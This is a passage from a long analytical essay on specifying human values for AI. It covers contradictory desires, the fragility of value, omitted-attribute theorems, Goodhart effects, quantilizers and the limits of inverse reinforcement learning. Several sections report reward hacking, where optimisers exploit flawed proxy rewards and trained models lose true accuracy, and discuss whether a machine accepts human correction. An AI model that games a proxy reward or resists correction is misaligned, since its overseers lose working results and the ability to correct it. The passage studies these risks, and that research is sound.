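so the average utility $\bar{V}$ would equal $\bar{P}$, the average satisfaction of people's own projects. The 1% that looked negligible would decide everything. If the weight on the first term were a full 1, any equal utilities would fit, and a world of perfect preference utilitarians would have no preferences to satisfy.

### Contradictory desires

Jerzak describes a group of friends choosing a restaurant. His strongest desire is to eat wherever the others most want to eat, and theirs is to eat wherever he most wants to. A program that looked up his preference would have to look up theirs, then his again, and would never stop. The recursion theorem lets a program refer to itself but doesn't guarantee that the program will produce an answer.

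In the main example, Mal most wants Ben not to get what he most wants, while Ben most wants Mal to get what she most wants. If Mal gets her wish, Ben doesn't get his, which means that Mal doesn't get hers. If Mal doesn't get her wish, Ben gets his, which means that Mal gets hers. Either desire would be fine alone, but together they produce a contradiction, and each takes only one line to describe.

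Jerzak finds it hard to deny that two people can have these desires at the same time. Suppose Ben at first wants only for his friend Monika to get a job, so Mal gets her wish if Monika is turned down. Later Ben forgets about Monika and begins to wish Mal well. If the two desires can't coexist, either his change of heart has removed Mal's desire without changing anything in her, or something has stopped him from wishing her well. Replacing Mal's desire with a list of particular things she wants Ben not to have wouldn't help either. If he stopped wanting ice cream and started wanting macaroons, she would try to keep him from getting macaroons, and we can predict that only if her desire refers to his desires.

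He concludes that it is indeterminate whether Mal and Ben get what they want, and accepts that this means giving up some rules of classical logic. The more modest practical lesson for someone writing a specification is that V may be undefined for some outcomes, however long its description is, so the machine needs an instruction for those cases.

The same problem can arise for a single person. According to one theory of welfare, a person's life goes well at a given moment to the extent that she is getting what she wants. Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, considers a man whose ordinary desires, such as those for cold beer and warm weather, are mostly unmet and contribute −6 to his welfare. He also has a desire of strength 10 to be badly off, meaning to have welfare below zero. If that desire is satisfied, his welfare is 10 − 6 = 4, so he isn't badly off and the desire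 isn't satisfied. If it is frustrated, his welfare is −10 − 6 = −16, so he is badly off and the desire is satisfied.

Critics use this contradiction as an argument against the theory. Heathwood's *The Problem of Defective Desires* defends the theory against this argument and against objections based on several other kinds of supposedly bad desire. Skow recounts Heathwood's observation that a similar contradiction arises without any theory of welfare if a person's only desire is that none of her desires be satisfied. The simplest reply is that nobody can really have such a desire, even if they say they do. A defender of the theory could say the same about the desire to be badly off.

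Skow gives two cases that make this reply look strained. In the first, a man wants to be badly off with strength 10 and wants salty peanuts with strength 20. While he is eating peanuts, his welfare is 10 and there is no contradiction. But as he eats, he wants the peanuts less, and once that desire falls below 10, a contradiction appears. On this reply, he must then suddenly stop wanting to be badly off, although as far as he can tell only his appetite has changed. In the second case, one person wants only that another be well off, and the other wants only that the first be badly off. This also produces a contradiction, yet it is hard to believe that two people couldn't have these desires. Ben Bradley also objects that the reply uses the theory under attack to decide which desires are possible.

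Skow prefers to let satisfaction come in degrees, from 1 for complete satisfaction to −1 for complete frustration. Suppose welfare W can range from −M to M, and the man's wish to be badly off is satisfied to the degree −W/M. His welfare is then

$$W = -6 + 10\left(-\frac{W}{M}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad W = \frac{-6M}{M+10}.$$

If M is 20, the wish is satisfied to degree 0.2, which raises his welfare from −6 to −4, but he is still badly off. Some level of welfare will fit as long as the degree of satisfaction changes smoothly with welfare, even if not in a straight line.

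The solution still excludes a desire that is completely satisfied just below zero and not at all satisfied at zero or above. Skow doubts anybody has such a desire, and says that people can't discover by introspection whether they do. That seems reasonable for people, but a programmer could easily give a machine a desire with a sharp cut-off.

Degrees of satisfaction also make a specification longer. If desires can only be satisfied or not, the sentence "I want to finish the marathon in three hours" is enough to determine when the desire is satisfied. If there are degrees, the specification must also include how much a time of 3:01 is worth and how slow the runner can be before the result counts against her. Skow admits that he has no general theory of this. Each desire would need its own curve relating outcomes to degrees of satisfaction, and the wording of the desire doesn't supply one.

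Some self-referential desires are consistent but don't determine whether the person is well off. If a person's only desire is to be well off, we can suppose without contradiction that she is well off, because then she has what she wants, or that she is badly off, because then she doesn't. This is the sisters' problem in the third row of the table, but with only one person.

Wanting some of your desires to go unsatisfied is a milder and more familiar version of wanting to fail. In *Wanting not to get what you want*, Bertram (2008) says he wants this over the course of his life, even assuming that he is rational and fully informed. For most people this is harmless, because something else they want will go unsatisfied anyway. But if someone gets everything else she wants, her desire that at least one of her desires go unsatisfied is satisfied if and only if it is not. Changing "one of my desires"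 to "one of my other desires" removes the contradiction, so that one word determines whether V is defined for lives in which every other desire is satisfied.

### Why the end of reflection depends on the beginning

Defining welfare by informed preferences might avoid the contradiction, since people who had thought clearly might no longer want to be badly off. But people's second-order desires affect how they think about their desires, and therefore which preferences they end up with.

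In the 2011 LessWrong discussion about reflective equilibrium, Wei Dai asked himself why he might dislike a future in which nobody got bored and everyone could enjoy the same thing over and over. The reason seemed to be that he disliked things that are too easy. When he asked why, he could find little except a wish to show other people that he enjoys a challenge, and he didn't want to base his real preferences on that. This last step relied on a second-order desire not to have values that come from showing off. Someone without that desire could agree with the rest of his reasoning and still value challenge.

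The participant who said that liking simplicity and being wary of it could lead to different values was thinking of people who change themselves repeatedly and without restriction. He said a stupid person who did that would "just end up someplace stupid", and he thought this made reflective equilibrium almost useless for building an AI that people could trust. Dai replied that people could diverge even without altering their brains, because they use some intuitions to decide what to do about other intuitions, and they don't all start with the same ones.

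Some values, such as love for one's family, add to the effect because people who hold them avoid reflection that might weaken them. One commenter objected that people protect their beliefs in the same way, and nobody takes that as a reason to keep a belief. The objection is fair if there are moral facts that can make a value mistaken. If there aren't, it is less clear what mistake people would be making by protecting their values.

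A simple model shows how much the starting point can matter. Suppose a taste for simplicity has weight w in a person's reflections and a wariness of simplicity has weight 1 − w. Suppose also that each leads the person to thoughts that strengthen it, so that every round of reflection squares the odds between them. After seven rounds, someone who starts with w = 0.51 reaches 0.994 and someone who starts with w = 0.49 reaches 0.006, so they end with opposite views about what to keep.

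If each round took the square root of the odds instead, a person who started at 0.99 would be at 0.51 after seven rounds, and everybody would end up in nearly the same place. The outcome depends on whether second-order desires reinforce themselves, much as the sisters' utilities settled down only when their feelings didn't reinforce each other too strongly. Nobody in the discussion had evidence about which model real people resemble. One later commenter thought that reflection mostly puts desires in order and discards few of them. He approved of reading funny websites less than of writing his novel, but he didn't object to the websites after a good day's writing. If most reflection works this way, the starting point still affects the order, but fewer values are at risk of disappearing.

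When only two endpoints are possible, a single bit can record which one a person would reach, but working out that bit from the person is harder. In the model where the odds are squared, a machine that overestimated w by 0.02 could estimate someone's w as 0.51 when it was really 0.49. Seven rounds later, the machine would have the wrong values for her, even if it had accurately recorded everything else she wanted.

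## What is lost when a specification leaves part of the values out

If a much shorter approximation would serve a person nearly as well as her exact utility function V, a programmer has little reason to care whether V is as long as her mind. Yudkowsky doubts that such an approximation would serve her that well. In 2009 he argued that value is fragile, meaning that a future shaped by slightly wrong values could be worth almost nothing to people.

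### Boredom and the missing fifty bytes

Yudkowsky's best-known example leaves out boredom. Suppose an AI has every human value except the dislike of doing the same thing over and over. To give people wonderful experiences, it searches for the best one, then fills the galaxies with people living through that same moment forever, because variety would only lower the score. Human boredom is also selective in a way that would be hard to write down. As Yudkowsky notes in *In Praise of Boredom*, people don't want to get bored with breathing. He lists values whose loss, even singly, would destroy most of the future's potential value, and he puts boredom at the top with sympathy and consciousness.

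In Arbital's example, which uses invented figures, an exact specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes. An AI with 950 of them might achieve 0% of the possible value instead of 95%, because the missing 50 might be the part that requires a conscious being to experience the happiness. The example works because a happy life that nobody experiences is worth nothing, however good the other 950 bytes are. The loss would be smaller if the missing 50 bytes recorded instead that the woman in the earlier examples wants to keep her late father's pear tree. An AI without them might replace the tree with a pond, and she would mind, but the rest of her life could still go well.

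We therefore can't infer the loss from the number of missing bits. The earlier ranking of a million outcomes took about 18.5 million bits, but a machine that can bring about any of those outcomes needs only the name of the best one, which takes 20 bits. It could do without the rest of the ranking, but an error in those 20 bits could be disastrous.

### Two goods

Suppose a machine divides 10 units of a resource between two goods, a and b, for a person. Its programmers left out b because it has only a twentieth of the weight in her values, so the machine puts all 10 units into a. If her true utility is 0.95a + 0.05b, she loses nothing, because a unit of a is always worth more to her than a unit of b. If her true utility is 0.95 ln a + 0.05 ln b, which has the same weights, the best division is 9.5 units for a and 0.5 for b, and her utility falls without limit as b approaches zero.

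| True utility | Best division (a, b) | Utility at the best division | Utility when a gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.95a + 0.05b$ | 10, 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| $0.95\sqrt{a} + 0.05\sqrt{b}$ | 9.97, 0.03 | 3.008 | 3.004 |
| $a^{0.95}\,b^{0.05}$ | 9.5, 0.5 | 8.2 | 0 |
| $0.95\ln a + 0.05\ln b$ | 9.5, 0.5 | 2.1 | Falls without limit |

With square roots, the first small amounts of b are worth a lot to her, but the loss from having none is limited, and she loses only about 0.1%. The third function multiplies the goods together, as consciousness seems to multiply happiness, so she loses everything without b. A small weight makes a term safe to omit only if the term is bounded. This was true for the preference utilitarian who gave her own projects a weight of 0.01, because all of her scores ran from 0 to 1.

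The disaster in the logarithmic case also requires b to be very close to zero. When b is 0.0001, the person's utility is still 1.73, compared with 1.61 from an even split. The even split becomes better only when b falls below about 0.00001. An optimiser that accidentally left a trace of b would therefore do her little harm.

### The omitted-attributes theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about goods that a specification omits. They describe the world as a list of attributes and assume a person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so raising some attributes eventually means lowering others. The person gives a robot a proxy, a score that rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

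According to the theorem, if two conditions hold, the robot will eventually push the person's utility below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. The first is that, for every level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that going far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can guarantee this, because trading one attribute for another eventually stops being worthwhile. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough for its loss to outweigh the gains elsewhere.

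The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among those that keep the person at level u or above. From there, the robot can raise the score further by slightly reducing an omitted attribute to increase one that the proxy counts. So the highest proxy scores all belong to states below u, and the robot moves toward those states.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four can total at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a sum of 16. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement first raises the sum to 20, when all four are at 5, but then lowers it to 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and the other two fall to zero. The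 designers end up worse off than they started, though not disastrously, because the example doesn't let any attribute fall below zero.

The table shows why both conditions matter. With the linear function, a is always the better use of resources, so the first condition fails. With square roots, b can't fall below zero and losing all of it does little harm, so the second fails.

Human values probably include several kinds of term. Consciousness looks like a multiplier, whereas the woman's attachment to the tree looks like a small, bounded term. If most private attachments are like hers, the mind-size thesis matters less in practice, because the personal details that make V long would mostly be safe to omit one at a time, and the values whose absence ruins everything would be few and widely shared. However, a maximiser would sacrifice every omitted attachment whenever it gained anything by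 doing so. The woman could lose the tree, her street, her friends' company and her favourite songs, and the combined loss could be large.

### Small errors in otherwise accurate values

A machine that learned its values from people would probably give some weight to everything they value but get details wrong. Neth pointed out in a 2026 review that the theorem doesn't cover that case. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies value functions that may agree with a person's almost everywhere.

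Cross and colleagues illustrate their simplest model with a railway junction that has two trains and two switches. People score the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the setting that scores 0 causes a crash. The machine gives the first three settings the same scores as people do but gives the crash a 1. Its scores are right for 75% of the settings, but it will always choose the crash. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and a machine could be wrong about just one and still choose it. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no outcome as perfect, any test that tolerates even one wrong score will let through some catastrophic value function.

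That shows only that such a function could pass the test, and training might rarely produce one. If the machine gave one setting a random score between 0 and 1, that score would beat the best true score, 0.9, only one time in ten. But if it gave random scores to 100 settings out of a million, it would score about 99.99% of the settings correctly and still almost certainly choose one it had scored wrongly. The result would be about as good as a setting picked at random.

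The size of the possible errors also matters. Suppose a machine's score for an outcome is the true value plus an independent error. If both follow bell curves with the same spread and an average of zero, an outcome that scores 10 has a true value of 5 on average, so harder optimisation still helps. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that this changes when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. A system can then reach arbitrarily high scores while the true value barely changes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a worse case, where the errors have a thicker tail than the true values. Among the top-scoring outcomes, a higher score then tends to go with a lower true value.

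### Experiments with imperfect rewards

Developers of language models often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers and then optimise the language model to score highly on it. In 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues found that as this optimisation gets stronger, the true quality of the answers first rises and then stalls or falls.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how this depends on the amount of preference data. They used a model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges to compare 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts, then trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, a small model selected the answer it rated highest from up to 8,192 candidates, and the large model scored that answer.

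The best true score that a small model could reach grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to this, 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40%. In their theory the largest possible gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ D)},$$

where D measures how far optimisation moves the system from its original behaviour. Once D passes roughly log M, further optimisation can't add to the gain and may start to exploit the reward model's errors. How hard it makes sense to optimise therefore depends on how much data there is about people's preferences, but grows only with its logarithm. The judge was itself a reward model, so the same test with human preferences remains to be done.

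Other experiments in 2026 trained the language model itself. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions, with a checklist for grading answers as the proxy reward, and tested it on a different set of medical questions. The model's true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps, then fell to about 28%. Its proxy score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the two grew from 29 to 44 points. In a similar run on science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

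In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model's accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points after it was trained for legal reasoning. It got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. Much of the decline came early in training. On a smaller test set, accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476, when by the usual measure the model's behaviour had hardly changed.

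That seems to show that a bad specification can do harm without extreme optimisation. But the legal reward was almost uncorrelated with being right, so it was much worse than a slightly wrong description of what people want. The medical run is closer to the case Yudkowsky worries about. Its true score fell by about three points but kept most of its value.

### How wrong the values are, and how hard the machine optimises

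Katja Grace, who researches AI risk, doubts that the usual examples are typical. She suggests that forgetting consciousness is like describing a face and forgetting that it has nostrils. Someone describing faces by hand might well make that mistake, but a machine that learns from examples can generate faces that look right most of the time. She expects learned values to have similarly mild errors. A hundred people working for a hundred years might also write a much more accurate description than one person could in an hour.

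A commenter replied that a maximiser would look for bugs in its model of human morality and exploit them. This reply is strong if the machine searches for the outcome with the highest score. A program that generates typical faces doesn't do this and can stay close to the examples it learned from. Grace's comparison therefore works better for systems that imitate good outcomes than for those that search for the best one.

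Jessica Taylor, who has worked on AI alignment theory, thinks human values are probably redundant to some degree. Trained neural networks often keep working after some of their neurons are damaged, and she expects values to overlap in a similar way. She considers boredom a poor example because it mostly serves other values. A machine without boredom might still avoid endless repetition if it cared about learning, friendship and achievement, which all need some variety. Another commenter objected that people find boredom unpleasant in itself. Even so, redundancy could limit the damage from leaving out a value, as long as the specification still includes whatever overlaps with it.

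The best general argument the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds behind the examples is that a slightly wrong utility function may track the true one among familiar outcomes but diverge from it in the far larger space that a powerful optimiser can search. The outcome it ranks highest would then be no better, on average, than a random one. The 99.99% accurate railway machine is an example of this. As Carlsmith says, the argument needs a better account of when and why the two functions differ.

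He also asks how much depends on extreme optimisation. Even mild effort towards making paperclips creates little that people value, but that goal is very different from human values. An AI that aims to be helpful, harmless and honest, but has slightly odd ideas of what those words mean, might with ordinary effort do much the same as an AI with the right ideas. Extreme optimisation would make their behaviour diverge. Some values also have a natural stopping point. An AI whose goal is to have at least one paperclip can leave almost everything else alone.

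The general argument may also prove too much, because people's values differ from one another's as well. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a future of repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky treats as worthless in his boredom example. If every small difference in values made a future nearly worthless, most people would have to regard each other's ideal futures that way, and perhaps also the future they themselves would choose after reading a book that changed their mind. Carlsmith guesses that many other people's ideal futures would be pretty great by his standards, though nobody has tested this.

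### Weaker optimisation and continued correction

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measure in bits how much a designer would have to tell a machine about her preferences, whether through rules or training data. They give conditions under which a very capable machine with a fixed goal would need an impractical amount of this information to avoid catastrophe. They assume that most outcomes are nearly worthless to the designer, and that a machine pursuing an unrelated goal would probably produce one of them.

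An incompetent machine is safe under these conditions. A robot with an untrained neural network, for example, falls over. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting a machine's abilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces something valuable. The designer can therefore use a shorter specification if she accepts a less capable machine.

Another option is to keep the system's abilities but have it choose less aggressively. In 2016 Taylor proposed a design called a quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the highest-scoring 1% of the available actions. At the junction with 20 switches, that would be about 10,500 settings. If the crash setting were the only one with a wrong score, the quantilizer would choose it about once in 10,500 decisions, whereas a maximiser would choose it every time. A railway that makes thousands of decisions a day would still have a crash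 within days, so the method suits occasional decisions better than frequent ones.

The effect of optimising for a flawed proxy also depends on where its errors are. Gentle optimisation helps when the errors are far from the system's ordinary behaviour, but it can easily exploit errors close to it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example small enough to calculate exactly, in which a system starts with a true reward of 0.31. One proxy overrates bad outputs that the system rarely produces. Moderate optimisation for this proxy raises the true reward to 0.67, but strong optimisation brings it back down to 0.40. Another proxy overrates an output that the system already produces often, and even a restricted form of optimisation then cuts the true reward to 0.04, while the proxy score is 0.87.

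People can also keep correcting the machine. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person can replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most to her then. If the robot moves slowly enough and doesn't waste resources, her utility keeps rising until the attributes that matter most are about equally important to her. If the robot can also hold the other attributes constant during each interval, repeated corrections lead to the best possible state.

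With the logarithmic function, a machine that maximises a could start from an even split and improve the person's life until a reached 9.5. At the even split, a little more of a is worth 19 times as much to her as a little more of b. At 9.5 and 0.5, a little more of either is worth the same, and she should tell the machine to stop. She has to notice when she would rather have more b, but she doesn't have to know the formula. A full specification would have to state in advance how she trades a off against b, whereas if the machine can still ask her, she can supply that information a little at a time.

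This works only if she notices in time and the machine accepts the correction. Arbital argues that a very intelligent machine would have to want to accept it, so the specification must at least get that preference right. Grace thinks the outcome depends on whether people can correct AI systems faster than those systems gain influence. For language models, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the divergence between proxy and true reward, but that each round helps less than the one before.

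## Whether a complete model of a mind reveals its values

A machine with an accurate simulation of the woman with the pear tree could predict how she would react to any plan or correction, but it wouldn't necessarily know what she wants, because people often do things they don't want to do. Its programmers therefore couldn't safely tell it "do what she wants" and never correct it again. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) proves that perfect knowledge of a person's behaviour is compatible with any values. It also argues that choosing the simplest explanation of the behaviour doesn't solve the problem.

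### A man who always picks tea

Mindermann and Armstrong divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function represents what the person wants by giving each action in each situation a score from −1 to 1. The planner turns those scores into behaviour, and includes the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The result is a policy π, a list of what the person would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. An observer who knows π has to infer p and R from it.

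Suppose a man picks tea whenever someone offers him tea or coffee. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | What a helpful machine should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational tea-lover | 1 | −1 | Picks the higher reward | Tea |
| Perfectly irrational tea-hater | −1 | 1 | Picks the lower reward | Coffee |
| No preference | 0 | 0 | Picks tea by reflex | Either |

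Offering him more drinks won't show which explanation is right, because all three predict that he will choose tea every time. The reflex explanation also works for any other reward function, since a planner can output π whatever reward function it is given. This is enough to prove the paper's first theorem, that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

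Compromising doesn't solve the machine's problem. If it always serves tea and the man hates tea, he gets −1 when he could have had 1, a loss of 2. If it tosses a coin to choose the drink, he gets 0 on average, a loss of 1 whichever drink he likes. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a general result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever a machine does, some reward function would make its loss at least half the largest loss possible.

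### Why simplicity does not pick the right explanation

A machine could apply Occam's razor by choosing the pair (p, R) with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity. To see why this fails, take any pair that produces π, including the true one. A short program can apply p to R to get π, build a reflex planner that always outputs π, and set every reward to zero. If $p_\pi$ is the reflex planner and c is the length of that short program, then

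$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c.$$

So no explanation of the man's behaviour is more than c bits simpler than "it's all reflex". The tea-lover also has a general version, who gets a reward of 1 for following π and 0 otherwise. The general tea-hater has the same rewards with the signs reversed, and a planner that picks the action with the lowest reward. Both explanations are about as simple as the reflex one.

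Reversing the signs of the true pair also leaves behavior unchanged. A mother who loves her daughter and is fairly good at acting on it behaves exactly like a mother who hates her daughter and is bad at acting on it in just the right way. If the reversed version took three more bits to describe, a standard simplicity prior would make it an eighth as likely, and a machine weighing only these two explanations would act on the mother's love. But "pick the highest" and "pick the lowest" take about the same amount of code, and which is a few bits shorter depends on the programming language.

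These results assume that the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly. They also assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which steps such as applying a planner to a reward function take little code. Someone could design a language that gave the true pair the shortest code, and there is no settled definition of a reasonable language. In his introduction to a repost of Armstrong's original argument, alignment researcher Rohin Shah notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to the methods machine learning uses to favour simple models, though he thinks it suggests that they would fail too. An appendix to the paper extends the results to complexity measures that count running time, including Levin's Kt.

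### Whether the true explanation is more complex

The inequality shows that simplicity can't favour the true pair by much. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that simplicity favours the wrong pairs, because the true one is considerably longer.

Part of the argument is that human irrationality takes a lot of detail to describe. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an effect known as anchoring. A full description of the planner would have to include how strong the effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and participants in a study of a well-known puzzle about risk sometimes changed their minds about the rational answer after hearing an argument. Any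 particular division into p and R therefore contains information about whoever made it that isn't in π.

Critics on LessWrong reply that the same reasoning would rule out finding the laws of physics. Physicists explain events by combining initial conditions with laws. An empty initial state and a single law that everything happens exactly as it did would also explain those events, and by the same kind of inequality, this explanation would be nearly as simple as any other. The critics also point out that π is complicated for the same reasons as the true pair. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might well run a biased planner on a reward function.

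That last point seems right to me as a matter of logic, but it helps a machine less than it appears to.

 

Suppose the shortest program for the man's behaviour has one part that ranks drinks and another that finds the best one available. The same program can also be described as nothing but a reflex. Choosing the simplest program may therefore identify the parts without showing which of them is the reward. Physicists can usually accept that kind of ambiguity because their predictions are the same either way. But a machine meant to serve the man's wants and compensate for his mistakes has to tell the two apart.

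### Looking inside the brain

The theorem uses only behaviour, but a simulated brain would also show how the man arrives at his choice. Sotala's definition of values suggests what to look for. In reinforcement learning, reward is what an agent receives now, and value is the reward it can expect from a situation onwards. Sotala thinks the brain encodes this kind of value in good and bad feelings. He defines human values as concepts that group together situations in which a person has been rewarded, and that the person has come to value for their own sake. If he is right, the idea of tea should carry a good feeling for the tea-lover, a bad one for the tea-hater and hardly any for the man acting by reflex.

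A machine could use this to tell the three apart, but only by assuming that feelings mark a person's values, which no brain scan can show. Sotala has to make a similar choice between wanting and liking, which depend on different processes in the brain. An intervention can suppress either one alone. He concentrates on liking because wanting without liking seems closer to a compulsion, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture. If the man craves tea every morning but never enjoys it, more scanning won't settle whether he values it.

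Feelings also change with circumstances. Rats normally dislike very salty tastes, but when deprived of salt they start to want it, even before tasting it in that state. A specification built on Sotala's definition would therefore need a list of feelings and the rule by which the brain updates them.

Armstrong describes a case where the observer knows the agent's entire program. The agent presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a different button until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. Pressing the switch might be like coercive brain surgery, which stops the agent doing what it wants. It might instead free the agent from an annoying social obligation, or change which button it enjoys pressing. The program fits all three descriptions. The example is a weak guide to people, though, because most of us would say such a simple device doesn't want anything.

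An appendix to the 2018 paper gives a more encouraging example. Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his confidence means he has an even better hand. She wants the money if her brain estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above half, and she wants to lose if it estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are below half.

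To use this method, an observer has to know which quantity in Alice's brain represents her chance of winning, but neurons aren't labelled with what they represent. Armstrong has since suggested adding assumptions about how minds are organised, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. Such assumptions would exclude many wrong labellings. He leaves open whether a few of them would be enough, or whether preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled to separate this way.

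### The assumptions people share

The missing assumptions, which Mindermann and Armstrong call normative assumptions, are about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. We can't derive them from observation alone.

Armstrong's post *Normative assumptions* illustrates such assumptions with three versions of the anchoring experiment. In the first, a random number affects what people will pay. In the second, people pay less to a vendor who insults them than to one who compliments them. The third is the same as the second, except that people know the exchange will be broadcast to the world. Even if the change in price were the same each time, Armstrong would call the effect of the random number a bias and the reaction to a public insult perfectly rational, with the private insult somewhere in between. The labels differ because of a judgement that random numbers are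 irrelevant to what people value and public humiliation isn't.

People make judgements like this constantly, and they often agree. For example, hardly anyone thinks that people whose bids are anchored to their social security number actually prefer prices that match it. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong attributes these assumptions to an "empathy machine" that everyone has through evolution. It makes other people's motives seem obvious, much as "Thor is angry" once seemed a simple explanation of thunder, though an angry god is far more complex than electromagnetism. A superintelligent AI without this machinery could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and Armstrong writes that it "would not be wrong."

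A reader called Veedrac objected that people really do like some things more than others. Heat isn't subjective just because we can choose a temperature scale on which hotter things get lower numbers. Armstrong denied that a generic outside observer would find any specific set of preferences in us, but thought that preferences as people themselves understand them were enough to work with. The programmer's task is much the same whoever is right, because even if there is an objective fact about what the man likes, the machine needs a rule for finding it in his brain.

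This rule is the J of the earlier bound, K(V) ≤ K(M) + K(J) + c. The theorem gives a reason to think that J contains some information of its own, but doesn't measure how much. Excluding the three degenerate explanations takes only about two bits, but many similar ones remain, such as the explanation that a man picks tea by reflex on weekdays and for pleasure at weekends. Even with a trillion candidates, 40 bits are enough to pick one, but somebody has to know which one to pick, and J has to be general enough to cover new people and situations.

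If the empathy machine is innate, its description has to fit in the genome's roughly 70 megabytes of functional DNA, along with instructions for the rest of the body, so the rule J is probably far shorter than a description of the brain. Much of J could apply to everyone, although the cultural differences suggest that people learn some of the empathy machine too. The woman's brain also contains her own version of the machine, so a programmer might be able to point to it instead of writing it out, perhaps by asking the simulated woman what she wants.

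### Translating a person's values for a machine

A machine that had found the woman's values would still have to express them in terms it could act on. Jessica Taylor points out that human values concern the objects and properties into which people divide the world, and a machine may divide it differently because its mind has a different design and because some human concepts are mistaken. Suppose the woman wants to keep the pear tree her father planted. Growers usually graft pear trees onto the roots of another plant. If a storm killed the top and new shoots grew from the roots, a perfect physical model would show which cells had survived, but it would not settle whether the tree her father planted was still alive. A harder case is a man who wants his late wife's ghost to be at peace. A machine with no ghosts in its model must decide whether his wish is empty or is about something else,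 such as how people remember her.

Taylor thinks that training on human text could bring a machine's concepts closer to ours. Each person's specification could then refer to those shared concepts without defining them.

Many values are also relative to whoever holds them. In Taylor's example, Alice wants good food in her stomach. If Bob adopted that goal word for word, he would fill his own stomach, so to help her he has to replace "my stomach" with "Alice's stomach". That takes only a pointer to Alice, but the translation is harder when a value depends on more of the person's mind, as taste in art does. To find music that moves the woman, a machine needs a model of her responses, because it can't rely on its own. Taylor compares the missing theory of how to translate values to relativity, which converts positions and speeds from one observer's frame of reference to another's. She counts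 this difficulty in favour of enhancing human minds, because an enhanced person pursuing her own goals wouldn't have to translate them.

### What inverse reinforcement learning can recover

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning avoids the 2018 theorem by assuming a particular planner. A common choice is a "noisily rational" person, who usually picks the better option and picks a worse one less often as the difference in value grows. Researchers can then calculate how much of the reward function remains unknown.

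*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward function that fits a noisily rational person's behaviour:

$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a|s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu_{t+1}(s')].$$

Here $\pi_t(a|s)$ is the probability that the person takes action a in situation s at time t, γ is the weight on the future, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the situations s′ that might come next. The function ν measures how good it is to be in each situation. It can be any function that is zero at the end, and each choice gives exactly one reward function.

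Suppose the man now picks tea 90% of the time and coffee 10%, and nothing that follows depends on his choice. The rewards are log 0.9 + ν for tea and log 0.1 + ν for coffee, so tea's reward is higher by log 9, or about 2.2. But ν could be 100 or −100, so his choices don't show whether he finds both drinks delightful or both disgusting. A machine that only serves drinks can ignore this, but it matters if the machine has to decide whether to send him to the café or the park and he has never had that choice himself.

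*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version of this result for much more general sets of situations and actions. The ambiguity in ν remains, and behaviour also gives no information about rewards in cases that the person's own choices never lead to. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two standard conventions for choosing a single reward function despite this ambiguity, one from econometrics and one from machine learning. The 2025 paper instead uses assumptions about sparsity and rank, which favour rewards with a simple structure. Simplicity can help here because the planner is already fixed.

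Another option is to watch people in more than one environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that if actions have sufficiently different effects in those environments, what a machine learns from them will carry over to new environments, even if it can't fully identify the rewards. If one environment lets the man choose between the café and the park, his choice reveals something about ν. But this works only if the assumed planner is right, because the tea-lover and the perfectly irrational tea-hater would still behave identically in every environment.

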